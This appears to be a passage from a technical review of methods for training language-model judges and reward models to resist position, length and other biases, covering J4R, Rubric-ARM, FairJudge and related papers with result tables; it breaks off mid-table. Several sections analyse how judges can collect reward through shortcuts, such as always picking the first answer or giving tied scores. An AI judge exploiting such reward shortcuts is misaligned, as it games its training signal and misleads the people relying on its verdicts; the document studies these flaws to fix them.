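Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each answer on its own, from 0 to 10. The judge receives a reward of 1 for both scores if the better answer's score is higher. Training therefore needs only labels for which answer is better, and nobody has to assign target scores.

A judge that scores each answer separately can't be affected by their order, but it can give both the same score. The 8B version ranked 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that it beats the judge that compares two answers directly, which was right in both orders on at most 43.9% of pairs.

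That comparison makes the scoring judge look better than it is. The scoring judge gives a definite verdict on more pairs, but it is no better at telling which answer is right. It was wrong on 36.8% of pairs, while the comparing judge was wrong in both orders on about 27%. If a tie counts as half right, the scoring judge's accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the comparing judge's average of 58.3%.

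Ties are a bigger problem when the labels come from people's preferences. On pairs labeled this way from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the 70B scoring judge reached 50.6% and the 70B comparing judge reached 66.3%. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the scoring judge to 65.1% but required 64 calls per pair.

### Grouping both orders together

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the plain correctness reward but changes which verdicts GRPO compares. The judge writes 16 verdicts for each answer order. If it always picks the first answer, all 16 are right when the better answer comes first and all 16 are wrong when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from either group because every verdict in the group earns the same reward. *J4R* combines the two into one group of 32 with an average reward of 0.5, so the wrong verdicts fall below average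 and training makes them less likely.

The combined group also reinforces the 16 verdicts that were right only because of the order. Xu, Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second comparison within each order. The judge hardly improved when trained with the combined comparison alone.

They further trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing fine-tuned judge, on about 10,000 pairs of answers to logic and math questions. They built the ReasoningJudgeBench test themselves, and it has 1,483 pairs.

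| Training | JudgeBench: right in both | JudgeBench: consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both | ReasoningJudgeBench: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting judge) | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, on a teacher's verdicts | 42.9% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 57.1% |
| DPO, on a teacher's verdicts | 46.6% | 68.3% | 38.8% | 69.7% |
| GRPO, better answer first in half the pairs | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
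| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| J4R | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

Using both orders as separate examples took twice as much training as J4R and still gave lower scores. Supervised training on verdicts from a teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B, made the judge worse on both tests. Xu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the teacher's text was too unlike the judge's own, and that the teacher's ability limited what the judge could learn.

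As with J1, most of the gain is in consistency. Averaged over the two orders, the judge's accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 30.9% to 35.5%.

The judge also got worse at some other tasks. Its score fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on HHH, the test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions. Xu, Zhou and colleagues attribute these drops to the specialized training data rather than to the grouping. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B instead, a weaker judge, both scores improved.

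*MJ1* (2026) combines the two ideas for a judge that also handles images. The judge gets an extra reward for consistency, and training puts 32 verdicts and their flipped versions in one group of 64. If all 32 original verdicts are wrong, training skips that example, because otherwise the judge could earn reward just for correct formatting.

### Rubric-ARM's test with three answer orders

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, which divides judging between two 8-billion-parameter models. One reads the request and writes a list of criteria, for example that the answer must have exactly two paragraphs. The other, the judge, checks two answers against the list and picks one. After supervised training, the researchers use reinforcement learning to train one model at a time, keeping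 the other fixed. Both models earn a reward when the judge picks the better answer.

Rubric-ARM puts the answers in random order while training the judge, which corresponds to the random-order reward above. When it uses the finished judge to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, it runs the judge on both orders and averages the results.

To test for position bias, they measured accuracy with the answers in a fixed order, with every pair reversed, and with a random mix of the two. The range is the highest of the three scores minus the lowest, in percentage points. RRM-7B is the smaller judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*. Rubric-RM is an earlier judge that also writes criteria but had only supervised training.

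| Judge | Answer order | RewardBench Chat | RewardBench Chat Hard | FollowBench | PPE-IFEval | InfoBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | Random | 77.7 | 69.5 | 65.5 | 51.0 | 68.2 | 53.2 |
| | Fixed | 73.9 | 61.6 | 53.8 | 29.6 | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| | Reversed | 82.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| | Range (average 22.08) | 8.2 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 46.2 | 11.9 | 44.0 |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5 | Random | 83.0 | 70.0 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
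| | Fixed | 82.1 | 63.4 | 57.1 | 54.8 | 81.8 | 53.8 |
| | Reversed | 82.4 | 71.1 | 56.3 | 50.4 | 69.9 | 54.1 |
| | Range (average 4.58) | 0.9 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| RM-R1-7B, from DeepSeek | Random | 85.3 | 67.3 | 69.7 | 51.0 | 70.3 | 56.5 |
| | Fixed | 87.1 | 67.3 | 79.0 | 52.8 | 78.3 | 53.2 |
| | Reversed | 82.7 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 54.7 | 68.4 | 60.6 |
| | Range (average 6.15) | 4.4 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
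| Rubric-RM | Random | 88.2 | 74.1 | 76.1 | 67.0 | 80.8 | 65.4 |
| | Fixed | 87.4 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 70.8 | 80.9 | 66.4 |
| | Reversed | 88.7 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| | Range (average 2.47) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | Random | 89.4 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 70.8 | 86.1 | 65.9 |
| | Fixed | 89.9 | 79.4 | 84.9 | 71.8 | 86.1 | 65.3 |
| | Reversed | 88.4 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 71.0 | 87.9 | 66.9 |
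| | Range (average 1.27) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Reversing the answer order changed RRM-7B's accuracy by 46.2 points on PPE-IFEval and the Qwen-based RM-R1-7B's by 11.9 points on InfoBench. Rubric-ARM's accuracy never varied by more than 1.8 points, which may be noise.

However, accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change. In J1's results, the prompted Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.7% and 54.1% in the two orders of PPE Correctness, even though swapping the answers changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% in both orders, so its accuracy would look stable.

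RRM-7B's large swings suggest that at least PPE-IFEval and IFBench are unbalanced enough to reveal a general preference for one position. Reversing the answers changed Rubric-ARM's scores on these two tests by only 0.8 and 1.6 points, so it probably has little such preference. It could still favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Xu, Liu and colleagues don't report how often reversing the answers changes its verdict, which would show whether it does.

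The Rubric-ARM paper credits random shuffling with greatly reducing position bias, but its reported ablations cover only the training schedule and the format reward. Rubric-RM was already fairly stable without reinforcement learning, with an average range of 2.47. Writing the criteria first may explain much of this stability, because knowing what to check should make it easier for a judge to tell the answers apart.

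### Does reinforcement learning alone remove position bias?

The results for RRM-7B show that it doesn't. That judge was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one, and its prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. The paper's main text describes no swapping, balancing or consistency reward. Chen and colleagues used the same reward for RM-R1 and describe no order control in their main text either, although their training data include all the OffsetBias pairs.

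RRM-7B and the DeepSeek-based RM-R1-7B also started from the same model, a 7B version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but their average ranges were 22.08 and 6.15 points. The difference probably comes from their training data, prompts or settings.

RRM-7B's position bias may come from where the better answer appeared in its training data. If the better answer came first in 60% of pairs, a judge that always picked the first answer would be right 60% of the time and would earn more reward than one that guessed at random. This is only a guess, because the published results don't make clear which position RRM-7B favours or how balanced its training data was. Putting the better answer first in exactly half of the pairs removes the incentive without extra compute.

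Prompt instructions are a weak substitute for training on both answer orders. *JudgeLRM* (2025), an early judge trained by reinforcement learning, used a prompt that warned against order and length bias. J1's prompt had a similar warning, yet its 8B judge, even after training on both orders, changed its verdict on more than a third of PPE Correctness pairs when the answers were swapped.

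## FairJudge: perturbed pairs in staged training

Rewarding a judge for being right in both answer orders targets only position bias. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to counter several biases at once by training judges with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO. Their 8-billion-parameter judge agrees with the human labels on 76.8% of PandaLM's test pairs, about 7 points more than the model it started from. The paper reports no measurements of position, length or layout bias, so it's unclear whether the judge is also less biased.

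### Choosing the records

The training set, FairJudge-16K, has about 16,000 examples rebuilt from JudgeLM's records, each with a question, two answers and GPT-4's scores. Yang and colleagues grouped the records into 16 topics, labelled each record with its difficulty and its winner, and sampled across the combinations. This left 7,900 of the original 100,000 records, about half the number of examples in the training set, so they presumably used many records in more than one format.

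The sampling removed invalid or low-quality comparisons, which made up 10.8% of the original records, and raised the share of hard pairs from 6.1% to 16.8%. The difficulty labels come from GPT-4's scores, so a hard pair is presumably one with close scores. Close pairs do the most to reduce position bias, as the calculation for swap augmentation showed, but their labels are probably also the least reliable because GPT-4 has position bias itself.

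Yang and colleagues gave each record a rubric (a list of criteria for the task) and written reasons. They set aside another sample as a test, FairJudge-Benchmark-1K. The judges start from Qwen3-VL models, which can read images as well as text and have 2, 4 or 8 billion parameters.

### One example in three stages

One request in the paper is to shorten a 20-word sentence without losing any meaning. The sentence is about manufacturers "all around the globe" who are struggling to cut waste and make production more sustainable. Both answers shorten it to 14 words and leave out "all around the globe". The second also ends with a stray "Instruction:" and some dots.

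When DeepSeek-V3, a large prompted judge, scored the answers separately, it gave the first 6 and the second 8. It rated the missing words as an important loss in the first answer and a slight one in the second. When it compared the answers directly, it judged them tied.

Suppose the correct scores are 8 for the first answer and 7 for the second. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the judge receives the request, the answers and a rubric such as "fewer words, same meaning, nothing added". It learns to write reasons that follow the rubric and then to choose the first answer. In some examples, it also has to write the rubric.

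The second stage changes something irrelevant to quality, which can be the order of the answers, their length, their layout, the style of reasoning or the model that the text came from. Here, someone might pad the second answer with a few empty phrases. The training pair then consists of two verdicts on the same altered prompt. The sound verdict still chooses the first answer, while the biased one chooses the second because it is "more detailed". If x is the prompt, y⁺ the sound verdict and y⁻ the biased one, the DPO loss is

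L = −log σ(β·[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π is the probability that the judge gives a verdict, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen earlier copy, and β controls how strongly training responds to the difference.

In the third stage, the judge sometimes scores one answer and sometimes compares two, and GRPO rewards each output separately:

- For a comparison, the reward is 2 if the verdict matches the order of the correct scores, and 0 otherwise. Here, only choosing the first answer earns the 2.
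- For a single score, the reward is max(0, 2 − |correct score − judge's score|). Giving the first answer 8 earns 2, giving it 7 or 9 earns 1, and anything further away earns nothing.
- For a task with a short label as its answer, the reward is 2 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

Yang and colleagues write the full objective as a weighted sum, L_SFT + λ_DPO·L_DPO + λ_GRPO·L_GRPO, but describe the stages as running one after another.

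### Learning from a biased verdict

Swap augmentation trains the judge on right verdicts alone, in both answer orders, which makes a biased verdict less likely only by making the right one more likely. DPO directly lowers the relative probability of the biased verdict, including the reasons given for it. A judge can therefore learn that "more detailed" is a bad reason for choosing a padded answer.

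This difference matters more when verdicts are long. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), which trained the earlier judge Con-J on pairs of verdicts, argues that supervised training may mostly teach a judge to imitate wording that good and bad verdicts share. DPO depends on the contrast between the two verdicts, so it puts more weight on the parts that differ.

However, DPO doesn't automatically reduce position bias, even when the training data include both orders. Take a judge that outputs only its choice, and let X be the better answer. In the notation from the JudgeLM section, its logit for choosing X is d + b when X comes first and d − b when X comes second. DPO looks only at how far these logits have moved from the frozen copy, so with one training pair in each order the loss is

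L = log(1 + e^(−β(Δd+Δb))) + log(1 + e^(−β(Δd−Δb)))

where Δd and Δb are the changes in d and b since the start of the stage. The loss is convex and symmetric in Δb, so for any Δd it is lowest at Δb = 0. In other words, the best position bias is whatever the judge had before. Supervised training on the same two prompts would push b itself to zero. DPO can still make verdicts more consistent by increasing d, but it reduces b only if more of the training pairs come from the order in which the judge tends to go wrong.

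J4R's experiments fit this account, since DPO on a teacher's verdicts left the judge's consistency on JudgeBench almost unchanged.

The rejected verdicts need to be mistakes that the judge's own bias would cause. The main text of *FairJudge* describes these verdicts as systematically biased, but according to its appendix, the preferred verdicts come from a stronger teacher and the rejected ones from a weaker judge. These two models may differ in knowledge and writing style as well as bias, so the new judge could lower its loss just by imitating the teacher's style. The weaker judge might also favour the first answer while the new one favours the second, and its mistakes would then teach the wrong correction. Con-J avoids some of these problems by drawing both verdicts from the same model.

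### A consistency reward that doesn't check consistency

The third stage is meant to stop a judge from contradicting itself, as DeepSeek-V3 did on the manufacturing sentence. The paper's main text describes a reward that is higher when separate scores and direct comparisons lead to the same result. But the formula only compares each output with the correct label, not the judge's scores with its own choice.

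One advantage of this is that a judge can't earn a reward by being wrong in the same way twice. A judge that matched every label would also be perfectly consistent. If a judge misses some labels, though, the reward can favour contradictions. The table shows four ways of scoring the two answers, assuming the judge correctly chooses the first in a direct comparison.

| Judge's scores (correct: 8 and 7) | Combined reward for the scores | Do the scores fit the choice? |
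|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 4 | Yes |
| 8 and 8 | 3 | No |
| 9 and 8 | 2 | Yes |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | No |

A judge that gives both answers the same score gets a higher reward than one that scores both a point too high but ranks them correctly. There is also no extra penalty for reversing the order. A reward for ranking the two answers correctly, like the one J1 used for its scoring judge, would fix this.

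The target scores may also be a problem. In JudgeLM's records, GPT-4 scored both answers in a single prompt, so each score could depend on the other answer and on which came first. If Yang and colleagues used these scores as targets, the judge had to predict each one from a single answer.

### How often the judge agrees with the labels

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that match the labels. People labelled the PandaLM pairs, while GPT-4 produced the JudgeLM labels. The untrained model, Qwen3-VL-8B, appears twice because the paper reports two sets of results for it.

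| Judge | PandaLM | JudgeLM test | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, in the ablation | 69.63 | 73.84 | 66.35 |
| Untrained, in the main results | 70.05 | 72.15 | 63.93 |
| FairJudge-8B without supervised fine-tuning | 74.07 | 76.32 | 68.62 |
| FairJudge-8B without DPO | 75.70 | 77.58 | 68.15 |
| FairJudge-8B without GRPO | 74.50 | 76.78 | 68.85 |
| FairJudge-8B, all three stages | 76.83 | 78.82 | 71.50 |
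| JudgeLM-7B | 66.77 | 78.00 | 69.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 72.80 | 79.59 | 67.45 |

The gain on PandaLM is the strongest result. The 8B judge gets about 70 more of the 999 human-labelled pairs right and beats a prompted model nine times its size. On RewardBench, accuracy improves less over the untrained model, rising from 82.08% to 84.79%.

Removing the DPO stage, the one meant to counter bias, lowers agreement by 1.13 points on PandaLM (only about 11 pairs), 1.24 on JudgeLM's test and 3.35 on FairJudge-Benchmark-1K. Removing either of the other stages lowers agreement more on the first two tests. The two sets of results for the untrained model differ by 0.42, 1.69 and 2.42 points on the same three tests, so a change in setup alone can move the scores about as much as DPO does.

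A larger judge isn't consistently better either. The 4B judge scores lower than the 2B judge on PandaLM (69.31% against 71.53%) but higher on the other two tests.

At least one row of the ablation may also be wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning matters most, and the largest drop they cite is on FairJudge-Benchmark-1K. But the four figures for the judge trained without this step (agreement, precision, recall and F1) are identical to those for a variant of the finished judge in an appendix to the paper's first version. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the rows is probably mislabelled.

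Yang and colleagues report that FairJudge-8B beats JudgeLM-7B by 0.82 points on JudgeLM's own test, but the score Zhu and colleagues reported for JudgeLM-7B would put JudgeLM-7B ahead by 2.29 points. The two papers may have used different settings. Yang and colleagues also leave out JudgeLM-33B, whose published scores are slightly lower than FairJudge-8B's on PandaLM but about 10 points higher on JudgeLM's test. Still, FairJudge-8B comes close to JudgeLM-7B with less than a tenth as many source records, though it also started from a much newer model.

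### Which biases fell?

The abstract of the first version claims that FairJudge "reduces non-semantic biases". The ICML abstract narrows this to "selected non-semantic biases", but neither it nor the results in the main text and appendices identify them. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the verdict changes when the answers are swapped, or when one is made longer or given headings and bold type. They also don't test the judge with and without references to measure format bias as JudgeLM defines it.

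The agreement scores can't fill this gap. Reducing bias would raise agreement if bias had caused many of the judge's mistakes, but the judge could also improve its agreement by learning from a stronger teacher's verdicts while remaining just as biased. Running the existing test pairs in both orders would have measured position bias directly. Zhu and colleagues did this for JudgeLM, so there was already a figure to compare with.

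Evidence from other judges doesn't settle whether DPO reduces bias. The review *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SFR-Judges, which learn from good and bad verdicts through DPO combined with supervised training. It reports that they led on 10 of 13 benchmarks and that the method reduces position and length bias, but it doesn't separate the effect of DPO from that of the supervised training.

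### Separate scores against direct comparisons

FairJudge directly measures whether a judge's separate scores for answers agree with its comparisons of them. Yang and colleagues call this consistency too, though it is unrelated to answer order. On FairJudge-Benchmark-1K, the 8B judge's scores and comparisons agreed on 65.52% of items, up from 60.59% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. For the other judges they tested, agreement ranged from 46.00% to 54.21%.

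The trained judge still contradicts itself on more than a third of the items. The paper doesn't give this figure for a judge trained without GRPO, so the gain could have come from an earlier stage. Like consistency between answer orders, the measure can't reveal a bias that affects every verdict the same way, such as a preference for longer answers.

Some of the remaining contradictions may come from the scoring scale. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that a judge using whole numbers often gives two answers the same score even when it can tell which is better. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. They used such averages over a finer scale and changed how the judge settles comparisons, which together cut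 the conflicts from 23.32% to 14.89% for Llama-3.1-70B without any training. The test sets differ, so this doesn't show that their method works better than FairJudge's, but a developer could easily try it first.

Getting a judge's direct comparisons and separate scores to agree is useful only if the better method prevails. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added irrelevant features that judges tend to favour and found that comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases, while scores flipped in only 9%. Changing comparisons to fit scores might therefore reduce bias, while the reverse might spread the comparisons' bias to the scores. FairJudge's reward instead pulls both toward the labels.

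### Labels from the same source

FairJudge-Benchmark-1K comes from the same process as the training data. No item appears in both, but they share question types, a rubric format and a source of labels. People checked the benchmark for structural errors and leaks from the training data but didn't correct the verdicts. A judge that learns the teacher's biases can therefore score well on it. JudgeLM-7B has the second-highest agreement on this benchmark, perhaps because it learned from GPT-4's labels too. It may also have trained on some of the questions, since Yang and colleagues sampled from JudgeLM's data.

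GPT-4 may also have favoured its own writing when it made these labels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, warn that a judge trained on a teacher's verdicts can learn to prefer the teacher's answers. JudgeLM's pool of answers includes reference answers, some from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of GPT-4's writing. Changing the source model in the DPO stage might reduce this preference, but neither GPT-4's labels nor overall agreement would show whether it did. The human labels on PandaLM are a better check on accuracy, though those results would also need to be broken down by which model wrote each answer.

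## Zhou et al.: rewarding correct verdicts on biased pairs

In the training half of *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter judge on pairs whose worse answer displays a chosen bias. They reported whether bias fell, which Yang and colleagues didn't do for the several biases they trained FairJudge against. The judge's bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of correct verdicts that turn wrong once a biasing feature is present, fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. However, the trained judge is more accurate on biased pairs than on clean ones, so it may have learned to penalize features that good answers can also have.

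### Building the biased pairs

For OffsetBias, Park and colleagues got attractive wrong answers by telling GPT-4 what kind of error to make. Zhou and colleagues start with the bias instead, picking bias types at random for each ordinary pair they take from GRAM-fine-tuning-65K, a preference dataset. For most types, they keep the request and the good answer, and GPT-4o writes a new bad answer that looks plausible, contains a subtle error and has the feature favored by the chosen bias.

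One user asks, "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The good answer gives 4 in a spooky style. GPT-4o's answer, written to sound confident, gives the result as "undoubtedly" 666.

Other biases don't depend on how an answer is written, so Zhou and colleagues change the order of the answers or the text around them. The table compares the training pairs for all 12 biases with those in JudgeBiasBench, the test they built.

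| Bias toward | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length, citations, layout, confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional tone, specific details | GPT-4o writes a wrong answer with the feature; the good answer stays the same | Gemini 2.0 Flash adds the feature to the worse answer and removes or weakens it in the better one |
| Gender, race | GPT-4o writes a wrong answer with an identity cue; the good answer stays the same | The better answer gains a statement such as "I am a woman"; the worse one stays the same |
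| Majority opinion | A note in the prompt says that most people prefer the worse answer | Same |
| Apparent second thoughts | The better answer comes first, followed by "wait, wait, wait" and then the worse answer | Same |
| Position | The worse answer comes first | Same |

### Do the pairs still have the right labels?

Adding a feature to a bad answer can make it better than the good one. In one pair, the user writes, "I want to argue with you", and the good answer offers a civil debate and asks for a topic. GPT-4o was asked for a wrong answer with an attractive layout, but it wrote a useful guide to arguing well, which was better than the good answer. GPT-4o also checks every finished pair, and this check removed 11.9% of them, including this one.

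Since GPT-4o was checking its own work, Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model from another developer. The two models agreed on 83.7% of pairs, which the researchers take as a sign that GPT-4o's preference for its own writing had little effect. This is weak evidence, because if the figure covers all the generated pairs, a checker that approved every pair would have agreed with GPT-4o on 88.1%.

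The human check is more convincing. Two PhD students examined 100 of the remaining training pairs, spread over the seven biases in the first row of the table. They found the intended feature in 87% of them, and the better answer was still better in 96%. On 100 test pairs, the figures were 95% and 97%. GPT-4o had most trouble with specific details, which it added successfully in only 10 of 14 pairs. So on about 4% of the training pairs, the judge is rewarded for choosing the worse answer.

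### The reward

The judge starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a short supervised stage, it learns from 100 examples per bias type, or about 1,200 if that includes all 12, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Then comes GRPO, in which the judge writes four verdicts on each prompt. The reward for each verdict is

r = r_accuracy + r_format

where r_accuracy is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and r_format is 0 if the output has the right format and −0.5 if it doesn't. A correct verdict in the right format therefore earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0.

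This is the plain correctness reward that J1 used. It doesn't mention bias, so the judge has to learn to resist bias from the pairs themselves. On ordinary pairs, a judge may often earn the reward by choosing the longer or more confident answer, but it earns nothing for that choice when GPT-4o has written that answer to be wrong.

Biased pairs may also teach the judge more, because under GRPO it learns nothing from a prompt when all four verdicts earn the same reward. If the judge is right 95% of the time on an easy pair, all four verdicts will be right 81% of the time. If an attractive wrong answer lowers its accuracy to 60% on another pair, the four verdicts will be all right or all wrong only 16% of the time.

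### Biased pairs or reinforcement learning?

The table gives results on JudgeBiasBench, in percent. The OffsetBias judge had supervised training on ordinary pairs plus OffsetBias data.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, clean pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Supervised stage only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
| GRPO only | 71.7 | 76.5 | 12.7 |
| Both stages, without biased pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
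| OffsetBias data, supervised | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 |
| Both stages, with biased pairs | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

The same training without biased pairs lowered BSR by 6.2 points, and including them lowered it by another 9.9, so they account for about 60% of the improvement. Each BSR is based on more than 3,000 correct verdicts, so the choice of test pairs can't explain a gap that large.

GRPO accounted for nearly all of the drop in BSR, since the supervised stage alone lowered it by only half a point. But that stage was very small, so the result doesn't show that supervised training on all the biased pairs would fail.

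The benefit of adding the supervised stage before GRPO is uncertain. It lowered BSR from 12.7% to 10.8% when GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, but BSR rose to 14.1% when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote it and to 14.3% when the examples contained only verdicts. The format penalty seems more useful. Without it, BSR was 13.6% and accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 49.7% to 42.9%.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with OffsetBias changes both the training data and the training method. They say that the OffsetBias data don't target specific biases, but they didn't train a judge on those data with GRPO, or use supervised training on their own full dataset.

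Their experiments with reward models separate the effects of the data and the loss more clearly, and in these the data mattered far more. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to output only a score, using a hinge loss, which pushes the better answer's score above the worse one's by a fixed margin. BSR was 33.3% with ordinary data, 29.6% with OffsetBias added and 14.4% with their own biased pairs. With a contrastive loss, which compares the good answer with several bad ones at once, BSR was 30.4% without biased pairs and 12.2% with them.

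The new data had an advantage over OffsetBias because they target the same biases as the test. Park and colleagues built OffsetBias before the test existed, and the test covers only some of the biases OffsetBias targets.

### What the biased pairs cost

On all four general benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used, the judge trained with their full method scores higher than the untrained model but lower than the judge trained without biased pairs. Their claim that the gain in robustness doesn't reduce general judging ability is therefore true only in comparison with the untrained model.

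Zhou et al. also varied the share of biased pairs. On the general benchmarks, a verdict counts as correct only if the judge is right in both answer orders. RMB is a broad benchmark for reward models, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one when their length and layout vary.

| Biased to ordinary pairs | BSR | Clean pairs | Biased pairs | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RMB |
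|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:4 | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 | 61.8 | 80.4 | 61.6 |
| 1:4 | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 | 59.3 | 79.7 | 60.7 |
| 2:4 | 15.1 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 59.5 | 75.0 | 59.7 |
| 3:4 | 11.1 | 70.0 | 78.9 | 51.7 | 58.2 | 72.3 | 57.3 |
| 4:4 | 11.9 | 71.3 | 78.2 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 75.2 | 53.2 |

Adding one biased pair for every four ordinary ones lowered the JudgeBench score by 3.7 points and the RM-Bench score by 2.5. The JudgeBench drop amounts to only 13 of 350 pairs and could be noise. The overall decline is less likely to be noise, because the average score on the four general benchmarks falls each time the share of biased pairs rises, from 64.3% with none to 58.2% with as many biased pairs as ordinary ones.

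A ratio of one biased pair to four ordinary ones gives the lowest BSR, but the BSRs for 3:4 and 4:4 are only slightly higher. The 15.1% for 2:4 doesn't fit a smooth trend, so BSR probably varies by a few points between training runs. The better reason to choose 1:4 is that it worsens other results less than higher shares of biased pairs do, with about the same BSR.

Reward models seem to lose less performance. With the hinge loss, adding biased pairs lowered the RewardBench score by 1.0 point but raised scores on the other three benchmarks by 0.6 to 2.2 points.

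### Did the judge learn to punish the features?

A judge that ignored the biasing features would be about equally accurate on clean and biased pairs. The fully trained judge got 72.1% of clean pairs right and 77.4% of biased ones. The two reward models trained with the contrastive loss were also more accurate on biased pairs, by 5.0 and 6.5 points, but all 18 existing judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were less accurate on them.

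Overcorrection could produce this gain, because the test has the same weakness as EvalBiasBench. For the seven biases in the first row of the earlier table, the test removes the feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one.

BSR can't show this, because it doesn't count wrong verdicts that become right. The published figures imply that, on the 4,504 test pairs, about 350 of the trained judge's correct verdicts became wrong and about 590 of its wrong verdicts became right. For the untrained model, the numbers were 886 and 416.

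Choosing the judge with the lowest BSR can even favour one that overcorrects. The 2:4 judge was almost equally accurate on clean and biased pairs, at 76.0% and 76.2%, as an unbiased judge should be. But it had the highest BSR of the four judges trained on biased pairs, because its verdicts changed about equally often in each direction. The 3:4 judge had a much lower BSR but was 8.9 points more accurate on biased pairs than on clean ones.

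A less worrying explanation for the gain is that rewriting may have made some of the worse answers easier to recognize. Zhou and colleagues also kept a rewritten test pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the better answer, which could have removed some of the harder pairs.

Separate results for each bias would help to decide between the explanations, but the paper gives only overall figures for the trained judges. In the 1,500 test pairs on majority opinion, second thoughts and position, both answers are unchanged, so a gain there couldn't come from easier answers. For gender and race, the paper describes training pairs with the identity cue in the wrong answer and test pairs with it in the better one, so a judge that had learned to mark down answers containing the cue should do worse on those test pairs.

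### Good answers that carry the feature

The deciding test is to put the feature in the better answer. Let p be the probability that the judge chooses the better answer, and suppose that

logit p = d + c·f

where d is the quality difference the judge detects. The number f is +1 if only the better answer has the feature, −1 if only the worse one has it, and 0 if neither has it. A judge that favours the feature has a positive c, and one that punishes it has a negative c.

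This rough illustration treats the average accuracies as if they came from a single pair. Accuracy is 72.1% without the feature and 77.4% when the worse answer has it, which gives d = 0.95 and c = −0.28. If this penalty on the feature explains the whole gain, accuracy should fall to about 66% when the better answer has the feature. If the rewritten pairs are simply easier, accuracy should stay between 72% and 77%.

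Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for length on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Each model compared a wrong answer to a math question with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a correct answer more than twice as long. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B chose the correct answer 84.9% of the time when the two answers were similar in length and 71.0% when the correct one was longer. The same model shares the lowest overall BSR among the seven reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested, so a low BSR doesn't rule out overcorrection.

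Any extra mistakes in the longer answers probably don't explain the drop. When Fein and colleagues removed the part of the model's internal activity that tracked length, its accuracy on long correct answers rose to 81.4%, while its accuracy on short ones barely changed.

A model may also penalize length on one kind of task and favor it on another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, was 25 points less accurate in this experiment when the correct math answer was long. Yet on JudgeBiasBench, which uses a broader mix of requests, lengthening the worse answer made 38.2% of the model's correct verdicts wrong. A good test for overcorrection would need to cover both kinds of task.

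In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that one-sided training causes overcorrection. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to choose between two answers to exam questions, with added claims such as "90% of people choose X". The table shows how often the model kept its original choice when they added the claim.

| Training | Claim supports the right answer | Claim supports the wrong answer |
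|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 63.6% |
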